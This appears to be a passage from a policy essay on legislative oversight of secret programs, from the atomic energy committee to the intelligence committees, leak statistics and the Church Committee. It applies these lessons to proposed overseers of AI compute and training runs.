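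After Hiroshima, Congress wanted a larger role. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, put the whole field under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Some legislators were uneasy, including Representative Clare Boothe Luce, who spoke of the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared national security would suffer without the commission. The same act created the joint committee to watch the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five seats from either chamber.

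The act had little detail about how the committee would work, but Congress gave it unusual powers, then and later:

- The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed," a phrase that Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and made every other agency answer the committee's requests for information on the subject.
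- It handled all atomic energy bills for both chambers. If the House and Senate passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise.
- From 1951, the commission had to submit certain decisions to it before acting on them. A plan to share restricted atomic data with another country, for example, had to wait 30 days while Congress was in session. The committee could try to block the plan during that time, although the threat was often enough. The Supreme Court later ruled out most vetoes of this kind.
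- Its senators held the hearings on nominees to the commission.

The committee also had more expertise than most. It averaged about 20 staff, while the law limited nearly all standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. Party leaders tended to appoint senior members, including several from the armed services and foreign relations committees. Members could join without giving up a seat elsewhere and could stay indefinitely. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, two House Democrats, joined in 1946 and were still members in 1961, when Holifield became chair.

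Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much the joint committee knew. He joined it in 1971 to find out how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them. He had not learned either in 18 years on the Armed Services Committee, and the military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the overseas weapons were.

### How the committee became a promoter

The standard study is by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published it as a report in 1961 and as a book, *Government of the atom*, in 1963. The report divides the committee's first years into periods. The committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began urging a "willing but cautious" commission to expand its programs. In 1955 it pressed for faster development of civilian nuclear power. After several years of conflict with the Eisenhower administration, it had largely won by 1958.

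Much of that conflict was with Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission from 1953 and also advised President Eisenhower. Strauss withheld some information from the committee because he thought sharing it would betray his role as a confidential adviser. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition to him, and Strauss declined another term in 1958. The senators on the committee got assurances that his successor, John McCone, shared their view of how the commission should work before they agreed to confirm him. McCone later sided with them even against the president's budget policies.

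The committee often led and the commission followed, so this was not a weak committee that the agency had brought under its control. The committee's own members found the arrangement confusing. Representative Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that there was only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the legislators and which to the commission. A later history in Power Magazine treats this mixing of legislative and executive authority as a major mistake.

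The committee and the commission shared the goal of developing nuclear power. Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the committee was its "positive sense of mission," by which they meant its commitment to this goal. That commitment compromised its oversight more than anything else did. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, and the committee, which should have worried about this conflict, also wanted more reactors. Symington was shocked by how close his new colleagues were to the commission and the Pentagon. He was especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's costly program for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

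Spending in members' home states may have contributed. In 1955 four of the committee's 18 members came from New Mexico, Tennessee or Washington, three of the then 48 states, which had the major weapons sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford. But Green and Rosenthal found that geography seldom divided the committee. Members made sure their states got a fair share of contracts, and by custom the seats were spread across the country, so no region could dominate. Belief in the technology seems to have mattered more than local spending.

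### The case for the committee

In 1962, one scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile Navy officers, and with nearly all progress in domestic atomic power. Green and Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful congressional committee in the country's history. They thought that without it the United States would almost certainly have invested much less in atomic energy and had less advanced technology. The committee got information while decisions were still pending, and claims of executive privilege had almost no force against it.

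They also listed the drawbacks. Because the committee presented both chambers with a single bill, other members had fewer alternatives to consider. It settled many important questions in private negotiations with the executive branch and answered to hardly anyone in Congress. Few other members knew enough to object. In a 1974 file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, White House staff noted that many members of Congress felt poorly informed about the subject, although the committee published numerous unclassified reports.

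This could have been capture or honest agreement. A well-informed person could easily have favored nuclear power in the 1950s, and the fights with Strauss show that members were willing to attack the commission. But those fights were mainly about control, access to information and how fast to build. When public concern about reactor safety grew in the early 1970s, some members did reconsider and wanted to turn the panel into a general energy committee, while others resisted. This split is roughly what one would expect if some members had been captured and others honestly agreed with the commission.

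The committee's position then weakened quickly. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the commission's new chair, reorganized its staff without the approval the committee expected, and the committee's divided members could not stop her. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory and promotional work to separate agencies. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in a 38-page attack. House Democrats stripped the committee of power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

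When the U.S. Congress abolished the committee by law, it kept the right to be "fully and currently informed" but gave it to the ordinary committees with jurisdiction over nuclear matters. This was probably the best response to the problem, because several committees with different interests are less likely to share the same enthusiasm, though more people then learn the secrets.

The same danger would apply to compute, although this is an inference from the atomic case, since no legislature yet oversees keyholders. A single committee for AI, which some proposals would create, could easily attract legislators who want their country to win a technological race or whose districts have large data centers. They might know the subject well and still question keyholders only about slow approvals. A second committee, with no responsibility for promoting AI, would need to see the same files.

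### The 9/11 Commission's verdict

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, an independent bipartisan inquiry into the attacks of 2001, judged congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional" and thought minor changes would not fix it. It proposed that Congress either create a joint intelligence committee modeled on the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, or keep a committee in each chamber and let each one both authorize programs and fund them. It also wanted smaller committees whose members could serve indefinitely.

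Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) quotes a senior Republican Senate aide who thought a joint committee would weaken oversight. "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee," the aide said, adding that even the atomic committee had not been very effective. Congress rejected the joint committee. The Senate also refused, by 73 votes to 24, to give its intelligence committee power over appropriations. All but one member of the Appropriations Committee voted against the change, and the exception also sat on the intelligence committee.

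In 2007 Lee Hamilton, the former vice chair of the 9/11 Commission and a former chair of the House intelligence committee, told senators that "the country is not as safe as it ought to be" because Congress was not doing its job. Members of both parties agreed with him, but little changed.

### Little reward for secret work

The political scientist Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, tried to explain why. She interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, nearly all of whom thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also counted the hearings of 15 House and Senate committees in five years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees came last in every year but one. Her other comparisons, some over longer periods, pointed the same way:

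| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees in the same chamber |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005, open and closed | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight and Government Reform 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Senate bills considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Senate members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
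| House members who served ten years or more | 5% | Banking 23%; Armed Services 32% |

Zegart's explanation is mostly electoral. Voters care less about foreign policy than about domestic issues, and they hear almost nothing about intelligence. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4 percent worked on foreign policy of any kind. Farmers live close together and reward a senator who understands crop subsidies, but no state has a similar concentration of voters who reward expertise in intelligence. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, remarked that a seat on the intelligence committee never brought anyone's district a bridge or a paved road.

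One committee staffer estimated that fewer than half of members came in to read the classified material. The share of the Senate committee's members who also held top leadership posts in the chamber fell from 73 percent in 1987 to 33 percent in 2007. New members usually arrive without intelligence experience. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the armed services committees typically had military experience. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science site, Zegart added that secrecy deprives Congress of the think tanks and interest groups that fill such gaps in other areas.

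Her counts have limits, which she partly acknowledges. They miss phone calls, informal staff work, and cases in which an agency drops an idea because it expects trouble from Congress. The hearing counts and lengths of service are harder to dismiss than the bill numbers, which are probably the weakest evidence because intelligence has never needed many laws. *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a CIA memo from 1953 or 1954, noted that the agency had averaged less than one law a year, while a single Congress had considered more than 20 atomic energy bills.

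Zegart found mostly neglect. Neglect makes a committee dependent on the agency's account, even though its members may have no affection for the agency, because members who haven't read the file can hardly challenge the officials who wrote it.

### The trouble with term limits

Both chambers originally limited service on the intelligence committees, partly to keep members from growing too close to the agencies. The House set a limit of four two-year terms, and the Senate set one of eight years, which it abolished in 2005. Former chair Bob Graham said learning the basics took half of a senator's time on the committee.

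Zegart doubts the official reason for the limits. If Congress had feared capture, she argues, it would have applied the same limits to the armed services committees, which face a similar danger. She thinks the limits survived because they let members move on to assignments that win votes. This plausibly explains why members liked the limits, but it doesn't show whether the limits reduce capture.

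The atomic committee had no term limits and a stable, expert membership, and it became an advocate for the technology it oversaw. The intelligence committees had high turnover and never learned enough to be much of a threat to the agencies. According to the CIA memo, someone suggested in the early 1950s that the atomic committee rotate its members so that more of Congress would understand the program. Rotation might have weakened the committee's attachment to nuclear power, but the committee would also have lost some of the knowledge that made the commission take it seriously. Rotating members while keeping permanent staff would probably preserve more of that knowledge, provided that the staff are not mainly people from the agency who expect to return to it.

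Giving policy and funding to separate committees makes overseers' ignorance worse. Agencies that dislike an intelligence committee's decision can appeal to the appropriations committees, whose members have less time to examine it. Senator Kit Bond said that his chamber's defense appropriators usually got through the entire intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes." Appropriators can overrule an intelligence committee even when its members have done the work and formed an independent view. In 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller revealed that the Senate intelligence committee had twice voted, with bipartisan support, to cancel a secret satellite program, but the appropriators had kept it going. The *New York Times* reported that the program's cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather.

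### Loyalty to the president in 2025 and 2026

Zegart argued that weak oversight had little to do with which party held power, and she predicted in about 2011 that it would not improve under President Obama. The Senate committee's study of CIA detention, already under way when she wrote, is one reason to doubt her argument, and the second Trump administration has provided a stronger one.

By July 2025 some observers thought that Republicans in Congress had stopped questioning what the administration told them about intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Congress Has a Chequered History of Overseeing U.S. Intelligence and National Security* called this a "permissive attitude" but also part of a long tradition of supporting the president's priorities. The administration has fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers during Trump's second term, including at least two analysts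 who had worked on an assessment that contradicted its policy on Venezuela. In November 2026 Reuters concluded in *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the Republican-run Congress had applied "little scrutiny" to all this.

A whistleblower complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, is a more specific test. An intelligence employee alleged in May 2025 that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Congressional leaders saw the complaint only in February 2026, a day after the press revealed its existence. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026), the reasons for the delay included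 disputes over classification, a government shutdown and changes of leadership in Gabbard's office.

The Republican chairs of both committees, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, rejected the complaint within days. They had reasonable grounds, because the inspector general who received it in 2025 had found the first allegation not credible, and her successor said he would not have treated the matter as urgent. But Crawford overstated their findings when he said both inspectors had found the complaint not credible. AP's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (2026) notes that the first inspector general had been "unable to assess" the allegation about the lawyers.

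The delay is better evidence than the complaint, because a committee that cared about its own access would want the delay explained even if the complaint was worthless. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said the law required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days, and she took more than eight months. Democrats pressed for the reasons for the delay, while Cotton dismissed the complaint as an effort by the president's critics and Crawford called the coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. Democrats had an obvious motive to embarrass a Republican official, so their persistence does not prove they were impartial.

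The same division appeared in July 2026, when the Senate committee voted 9 to 8 to advance Jay Clayton as Gabbard's successor. Cotton gave reporters the tally, according to *Clayton inches closer to intelligence chief confirmation vote* (Sivak and Grinstein, 2026). Democrats opposed him (CBS News, *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition*, 2026). One vote is weak evidence of capture, since senators of different parties can honestly disagree about a nominee, but it does show that a single Republican could have denied Clayton the committee's approval.

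Party control of Congress is about to change. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 54 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to the early count in the National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House committee from January, plans to investigate the firings, political pressure on analysts, covert efforts overseas and the administration's relations with contractors. He says there is already evidence that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics. If so, the Republican majority could have looked for that evidence earlier. But a burst of investigations after an election also suggests that how hard Congress looks depends on which party controls it. The Democrats' willingness to investigate will be tested more fairly when a Democrat is president.

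### When Congress did investigate

For most of the Cold War, legislators largely trusted intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Walter Pforzheimer, an early CIA lawyer, recalled that the agency's main problem with Congress was that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen."

That changed in December 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement inside the United States. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a temporary committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The Church Committee had 11 members and about 150 staff. They interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed about 110,000 documents.

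Besides the assassination plots and unreviewed covert projects, the committee uncovered large programs aimed at Americans. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams through a secret arrangement with three companies. The FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. In November 1975 the committee published its report on assassination plots, although President Ford had asked it not to. Its final report in 1976 made 96 recommendations on domestic intelligence alone, and the Senate created its permanent intelligence committee that May.

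The usual causes of capture were all weak in the case of the Church Committee. It had a large staff and could compare what officials said with their files. Most of its members had not built their careers on supporting the agencies, although two more sympathetic Republicans, John Tower and Barry Goldwater, refused to sign the final report. Watergate had made secret abuses a major public issue, so the work brought attention, and the committee's chairman, Frank Church, ran for president in 1976. Democrats controlled Congress while a Republican was in the White House, but partisanship cannot explain everything, since the committee also exposed abuses under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. William Colby, the CIA's director, also gave the committee more help than many in the administration wanted.

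Later committees have been tough under less favorable conditions. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee, chaired by Roberts, unanimously approved a report of more than 500 pages on the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons. It concluded that analysts had overstated most of their major judgments or lacked the evidence for them. The Republican majority criticized the CIA during a Republican presidency, but it put off examining how the administration had used that intelligence until after the November election. The committee finished that work only in 2008, when Democrats were in charge. Roberts does not seem to have simply served the CIA, and he was more reluctant to pursue questions about the president.

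The Senate committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election is the best evidence that members can overcome party loyalty. Between 2017 and 2020, the committee published five volumes under Republican leadership and with support from both parties, including damaging findings about the president's former campaign chairman. The House committee's investigation of a similar subject broke down. The committee's Republican chair, Devin Nunes, took information about surveillance to the White House in March 2017 before sharing it with his colleagues, and later apologized to them.

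The Senate committee's rules probably helped, since its majority is only one vote larger than its minority and the vice chair has real authority. But largely the same rules were in force for the 9–8 vote on Clayton, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Richard Burr, the earlier chair, and Warner, his vice chair, also chose to work together.

Most of these inquiries also began after the public had learned of a scandal or a disaster. Legislators who oversee compute keyholders could not count on such an event to prompt an inquiry, but they could copy the Church Committee's form without one. For example, every few years a temporary committee with its own staff could read all the keyholders' files, including the regular overseers' records.

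## Leaks from the legislature and the size of the informed circle

A temporary committee as large as the Church Committee would give about 160 more people access to the keyholders' files. Presidents usually resist telling more legislators, saying that Congress leaks. In late 1985 William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, wrote publicly that the intelligence committees had caused "repeated compromise of sensitive intelligence sources and methods" (Los Angeles Times, *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*). Senator Patrick Leahy, vice chair of the Senate committee, blamed the administration for the leaks and accused Casey of trying to end congressional oversight.

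### Who leaks

Dave Durenberger, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, also thought executive officials were largely to blame. In a speech covered in *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (Engelberg, 1986), he cited a newspaper column that had quoted a classified CIA report on the difficulty of checking whether the Soviet Union was obeying arms treaties. He said the disclosure had helped one side of an argument within the administration.

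His committee also counted leaks. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a law article on why the government punishes so few leakers, gives the result of that study and several other estimates. The main estimates are below, with two from other sources.

| Estimate | Method | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, first half of 1986 | Counted classified disclosures in eight leading newspapers | 147 disclosures, 9% of them from Congress | Leaks to other outlets; sources whom reporters disguised |
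| Leon Sigal, 1949–1969 | Read two weeks of front pages from two newspapers in each of five years | 2.3% of national and foreign stories relied mainly on leaks | Leaks that no later evidence confirmed |
| Harvard survey, mid-1980s | Questioned hundreds of senior officials, half of whom replied | 42% had leaked to the press at least once | Whether the information was classified; leakers who denied it |
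| Official reports, early 1980s | Agencies reported leaks to a security office | Six leaks in three years | Every leak that an agency did not report |
| George Tenet, former CIA director | Unknown | 95% of leaks came from the executive branch | Impossible to say without the method |

The official count is nearly useless. *Data Security Chief Cites Six Leaks in Three Years* reports it and contrasts it with a government study's description of leaks as a daily occurrence. Tenet's figure, which POGO repeats, may be right, but nobody can check it.

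The Senate study is better evidence because it started from published stories and did not depend on anyone's confession, but it still has serious weaknesses. The committee never published it, so outsiders cannot see how the staff decided where a leak came from. The committee also had a motive to blame the executive branch, because only months earlier Casey had accused the committee of leaking.

Babcock reports in *Probing Government Leaks an Unrewarding Task* that a 1971 CIA study found the leaker was often a "high administration official" promoting a policy. Pozen writes that senior officials meet reporters more often than civil servants do and gain more from talking to them. He knows of only one careful study of leaks from Congress, by Kathleen Clark, and it relies on anecdotes. She found that Congress had shared classified information with the press far less often than the executive branch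 had.

These totals still do not show that legislators are more careful than officials, because far more people in the executive branch know secrets. In the 1980s more than 4 million Americans had access to some classified information, and between 125,000 and 185,000 of them could see the most sensitive intelligence (*US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a study for Senate leaders found that nobody knew how many Senate employees had top secret clearance.

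Later figures show a similar gap. Smithberger (2018), in testimony to Congress, counted nearly 4 million people with clearances, including about 1.06 million federal employees and contractors cleared for top secret. The legislative branch had fewer than 20,000 staff, and only a few of them held top secret clearances. Even if all of them had held a clearance, they would have made up about half a percent of the total. This is a crude comparison with the 9 percent of leaks that the Senate committee attributed to Congress in 1986, but it suggests that Congress leaked much more per cleared person.

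That comparison is also unfair to Congress because most of the 4 million never learn of a covert action or speak to a national security reporter. A fairer one would be between legislators and the senior officials who know the same secrets, but nobody has published those numbers.

Individual leaks are just as hard to attribute. In 1988 the *Washington Post* revealed that President Reagan had approved covert action against Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler. A White House aide said this proved "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking." The Senate committee's chair and ranking Republican replied that reporters had called them before the administration briefed the committee. The *Post*'s editors told *Time* they had sources in both branches.

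### The Pike report

The best-known leak associated with Congress was of the Pike Committee's report, which the House had voted to keep secret. The committee, the House's counterpart to the Church Committee, had already clashed with President Ford over publishing classified material. In September 1975 it released a few words about Egyptian communications security that the CIA wanted to withhold. Ford stopped sending it classified documents until it agreed that he would have the last word on publishing such material.

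The committee then argued that this agreement did not apply to its final report. The full House disagreed and voted 246 to 124 in January 1976 not to publish the report without the president's approval. Daniel Schorr, a CBS correspondent, already had a copy and gave it to the *Village Voice*, which printed long extracts in February. Readers learned that the agencies had failed to foresee the 1973 Middle East war, and that the United States had secretly armed Kurdish rebels in Iraq and then abandoned them.

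Schorr's case appears in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019), but prosecutors never charged him. The House ethics committee spent months looking for his source. Schorr refused to name them, but the committee decided not to cite him for contempt. The source could have been someone in Congress or in the executive agencies, which had also received drafts.

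The leak still reduced the House's credibility. The House did not create a permanent intelligence committee until July 1977, more than a year after the Senate.

### James Wolfe and the search for leakers

In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced a large increase in leak investigations. The Intercept (2021) reported that he told Congress that November that 27 were open, compared with nine over the previous three years. The people the FBI questioned included James Wolfe, the Senate intelligence committee's director of security. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018), he had held the job for about 30 years and was responsible for the classified material the committee received.

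Wolfe pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about giving information to a reporter, and a judge sentenced him to two months in prison (Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*). Prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information, and he denied doing so. His case shows that a legislative employee can go to prison over contacts with the press, but it is much weaker evidence that the committee leaked secrets than people usually suppose.

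In 2017 and 2018 the Justice Department also obtained phone and text records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staffers (Green, 2024, *OIG Report on Trump Justice Department's Acquisition of Congressional Phone Records*). The records showed whom these people had contacted but not what they had said. Both members, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, were California Democrats on the House intelligence committee.

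When these searches became public in 2021, Democrats suspected that the department had targeted President Trump's critics. The department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that he had found no evidence that the career prosecutors who sought the records had done this, according to The Intercept (2024). The staffers were 21 Democrats, 20 Republicans and two people in nonpartisan jobs. Prosecutors had chosen them because they had received classified material shortly before it appeared in the news (Michigan Public, 2024).

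The inspector general nevertheless thought the practice dangerous. Dozens of staffers had become part of a criminal investigation for "nothing more than performing constitutionally authorized oversight," and others might now hesitate to ask for sensitive files. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process*, by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, recommended among other things that the department consider when a senior official, such as the attorney general, should be told in advance of a demand for Congress's records.

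Investigators can reasonably start a list of suspects with the staff who read the secret files shortly before publication. But staff read the files at that time partly because they concern current events, which reporters also cover. Diligent overseers will therefore appear on such lists more often than those who never open a file.

### The limits of June 2025

The argument returned after the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites on June 21, 2025. Several Democratic leaders had received no advance notice of the strikes. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites, but a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment suggested that they had been less successful. The assessment reached the press within days. The FBI opened an investigation, and the administration decided to share less classified information with Congress, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

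An unnamed White House official told CNN that the report on the Iran strike leaked soon after the administration put it on CAPNET, a secure system for sharing classified material with lawmakers (Shafaq News' *Trump to limit Congress access after Iran strike report leak* (2025)). House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats for the leak (Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025)). But the administration had not publicly alleged that CAPNET was the source (Good Morning America (2025)), and it offered no public proof when it announced limits on Congress's access. Officials in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could also read the report.

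Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked what Trump was hiding. Krishnamoorthi (2025), a senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the president that the plan threatened Congress's ability to oversee the executive branch. The administration had also postponed briefings on the strikes, whose result was disputed, from Tuesday to later in the week.

Ford's cutoff in 1975 at least followed a public act by a committee, whereas in 2025 the executive acted on suspicion alone. An executive that controls the files can punish Congress for a leak without establishing who was responsible, and it has an obvious reason to do so when the leaked document contradicts the president. Keyholders who supplied their own files to legislators could do the same unless the law prohibited it.

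### Eight people or forty

Suppose that each person who hears a secret has a small chance *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* people keep quiet is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one person notices an abuse and contests it, with *p* now standing for each person's chance of doing so. The figures below assume that each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking and a 5 percent chance of contesting an abuse. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

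| People told | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone contests an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 34% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 8, plus 3 experts who each have a 50% chance of contesting an abuse | 10% | 92% |

Expanding the informed group from eight people to forty raises the risk of a leak by 25 percentage points and the chance that someone will challenge an abuse by 53 points. The added leak risk applies to every decision, not only to the abuses. If one decision in ten is an abuse, then over 100 decisions the larger group would contest about five more abuses and leak about 25 more secrets. It would be the better choice only if contesting an abuse were worth roughly five leaks.

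Adding three experts to a group of eight leaders would give the group a better chance of catching an abuse than forty ordinary members have, at less than a third of the risk of a leak. This assumes that an expert is ten times as likely as an ordinary member to contest an abuse, which may be too high. But it suggests that a president who excludes all staff gives up a lot of scrutiny for a small gain in secrecy.

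The added risk from telling legislators also depends on how many officials already know. If 200 people in the executive branch know a secret and each has the same 1 percent chance of leaking, the risk of a leak is already 87 percent. Telling eight legislators raises it to 88 percent, and telling forty instead raises it to 91 percent.

A leak rate of 1 percent per person is probably much too high for ordinary secrets. In the 1980s, 31 members and more than 60 staff learned of proposed covert operations, according to *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*, an article from that decade. If each person had a 1 percent chance of leaking a given operation, about 60 percent of the operations would have leaked from the committees. The Senate study attributed about 13 disclosures to Congress in six months. If 60 percent of secrets leaked, 13 leaks would mean that Congress had received only about 22 secrets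 in those six months, and it surely received many more.

**Why independence fails**

People in the same group do not decide independently whether to leak, because most secrets tempt nobody and a few anger many people at once. Suppose that nobody would leak nine secrets out of ten, but each person has a 10 percent chance of leaking the tenth. Each person's average chance of leaking a secret is still 1 percent. The chance that at least one person leaks a given secret is about 6 percent with eight people and 10 percent with forty, so the larger group is much less risky than it first appeared.

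The chance of catching an abuse falls as well, because everyone reads the same file. If the file shows no sign of the abuse half the time, and each reader otherwise has a 10 percent chance of contesting it, a group of eight would contest it 28 percent of the time and a group of forty 49 percent of the time. Adding readers could not raise this above 50 percent unless someone obtained other evidence.

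The size of the group can also change how its members behave. A leaker among eight people is easier to identify than a leaker among forty. According to Babcock, the FBI often gave up on cases in which too many people had seen the document. People may keep quiet about an abuse because they expect someone else to object, which may be one reason nobody at the 2013 hearing publicly corrected James Clapper.

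Members also differ in their opinions, and one determined opponent can expose a plan. Representative Michael DeWine, an Ohio Republican, complained in *Congress Is Crippling the CIA* that anyone who disliked an operation could stop it: "All they need to do is call a reporter." His point is a problem for supporters of a larger circle, because each person briefed gains an informal veto over covert action. Congress has no formal veto, and nobody can hold an anonymous leaker to account for using the informal one.

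**When a leak is irreversible**

A leak can ruin a secret operation, but the harm often fades. The government can cancel a raid or move an agent, and once a raid is over there may be little left to protect. Leaked instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, by contrast, would stay useful to attackers for years, and nobody could remove them from the internet.

The relevant risk for that kind of secret is the chance of a leak over its whole life. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking every year, and the material stays dangerous for ten years, the chance of a leak is about 55 percent with eight people and 98 percent with forty. People who leave still remember what they read, so replacing members would increase the number of people who know the secret.

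The smallest circle is not always best. If nobody contests a reckless training run, the harm could be as irreversible as a leak, for example if the developer releases the model's weights and people copy them. These risks favor a small circle for material that attackers could use directly, and a larger one for the information that legislators need to recognize a bad decision.

### Leaks as a check on secret power

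Some of the abuses described in earlier sections, including warrantless surveillance and the bulk collection of telephone records, became public only through leaks. Leaks have also helped overseers who already knew part of a secret. After the *New York Times* exposed the surveillance program, Representative Jane Harman could ask a lawyer about her restricted briefings. She called a former CIA general counsel and got her first hint that the program was breaking the surveillance law.

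In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel on the CIA's payroll had links to the killings of an American innkeeper and a captured rebel. The CIA later dismissed two officers, but Torricelli nearly lost his seat on the House intelligence committee, according to Fox News' *Congressional Leaks*. The disclosure probably did more to correct the agency than a private complaint would have.

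A leak can also help the committees obtain documents they have sought without success. In 2013, NBC published a leaked Justice Department paper on killing American citizens abroad. The Senate chair had been seeking the secret opinions on the subject for more than a year, and days after NBC's report the White House gave the committees two of them. The Federation of American Scientists credits the leak for the release, though the pressure over John Brennan's nomination probably helped.

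Pozen argues that the government tolerates leaks partly because they are useful to it. He counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917. Much of what people call leaking is a "plant," which a senior official has authorized, or a "pleak," which falls between authorized and unauthorized. In 2012, for example, unnamed officials described the secret drone program to reporters, so the administration could defend it without acknowledging it.

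Plants, which are officially approved disclosures made to look like leaks, work only if readers cannot easily tell them from real leaks. If prosecutors punished every real leak, everyone would know that an unpunished disclosure had official approval. Pozen therefore thinks that officials leave some real leaks unpunished to protect their own plants. Citizens also benefit, because they learn enough to argue about programs that officials will not discuss openly, and he thinks this makes them more willing to accept the remaining secrecy.

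In *Creaky Leviathan* (2013), a reply to Pozen, the political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that plants and pleaks are useful but doubts that the government deliberately spares people who reveal its most damaging secrets. Informed readers can usually guess where a story came from by asking whom it helps, so sparing real leakers would not hide plants well. Sagar gives more weight to practical constraints on punishing leakers. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to publishers abroad, and presidents who punish leakers face loud criticism from the press and civil liberties groups.

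Sagar also doubts that anyone can judge whether leaks do more good than harm overall. Edward Snowden's disclosures may have intimidated al-Qaeda, but they may also have helped China hide its plans, and governments usually keep such damage secret. He would judge each disclosure separately. One that reveals serious legal or moral wrongdoing deserves praise, while one that reveals a secret but no serious wrongdoing deserves criticism and perhaps punishment.

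Pozen's explanation seems to fit the drone stories better, and Sagar's seems to fit Snowden's leaks better. Neither gives legislators much reason to rely on leaks for oversight. Pozen notes that the vast majority of leakers have no interest in reporting wrongdoing. His theory is also about disclosures that help executive officials, so it gives no reason to expect those officials to be as tolerant of congressional staff whose leaks embarrass them.

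### Leaking a decision or a method

Leaks are much harder to justify when they include hazardous AI information. No keyholder has yet held a file containing such information, so what follows is an analysis of the design.

Keyholders might approve a training run even though tests showed that a smaller model could help someone make a pathogen. A staffer could tell a reporter how the keyholders voted, that the tests had produced a serious warning, and that the developer had asked the keyholders to ignore it. That would be enough for legislators to start an inquiry. The story might embarrass the developer or alert a rival state, but it would not teach anyone to make the pathogen. Under Sagar's standard, the leak would be justified if the approval was seriously wrong.

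The same file might contain the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards and the instructions the model then produced. Publishing these would add little to the case against the keyholders and could help an attacker the same day. Because one document can reveal both serious wrongdoing and a dangerous method, Sagar's standard would also need to require leakers to separate the two and withhold the method.

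That is difficult in practice. A careful reporter will want to see documents before accusing a public body of recklessness, and a frightened staffer may copy the whole file. Editors provide some protection. Pozen notes that newspapers have often withheld especially sensitive details after officials warned them. But editors may not recognize a dangerous prompt the way they would a spy's name, and a leaker can bypass them by posting the file online.

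Pozen's case for tolerance also depends on adding up many disclosures, most of which do limited harm. That reasoning fits leaks about votes and warnings fairly well, but not leaks of a working method for causing mass death, because one such leak could outweigh the benefits of all the others. Keyholders could make a responsible leak easier by storing votes, reasons and warnings separately from the methods, so that a staffer who wanted to expose a bad decision would not need to copy anything an attacker could use.

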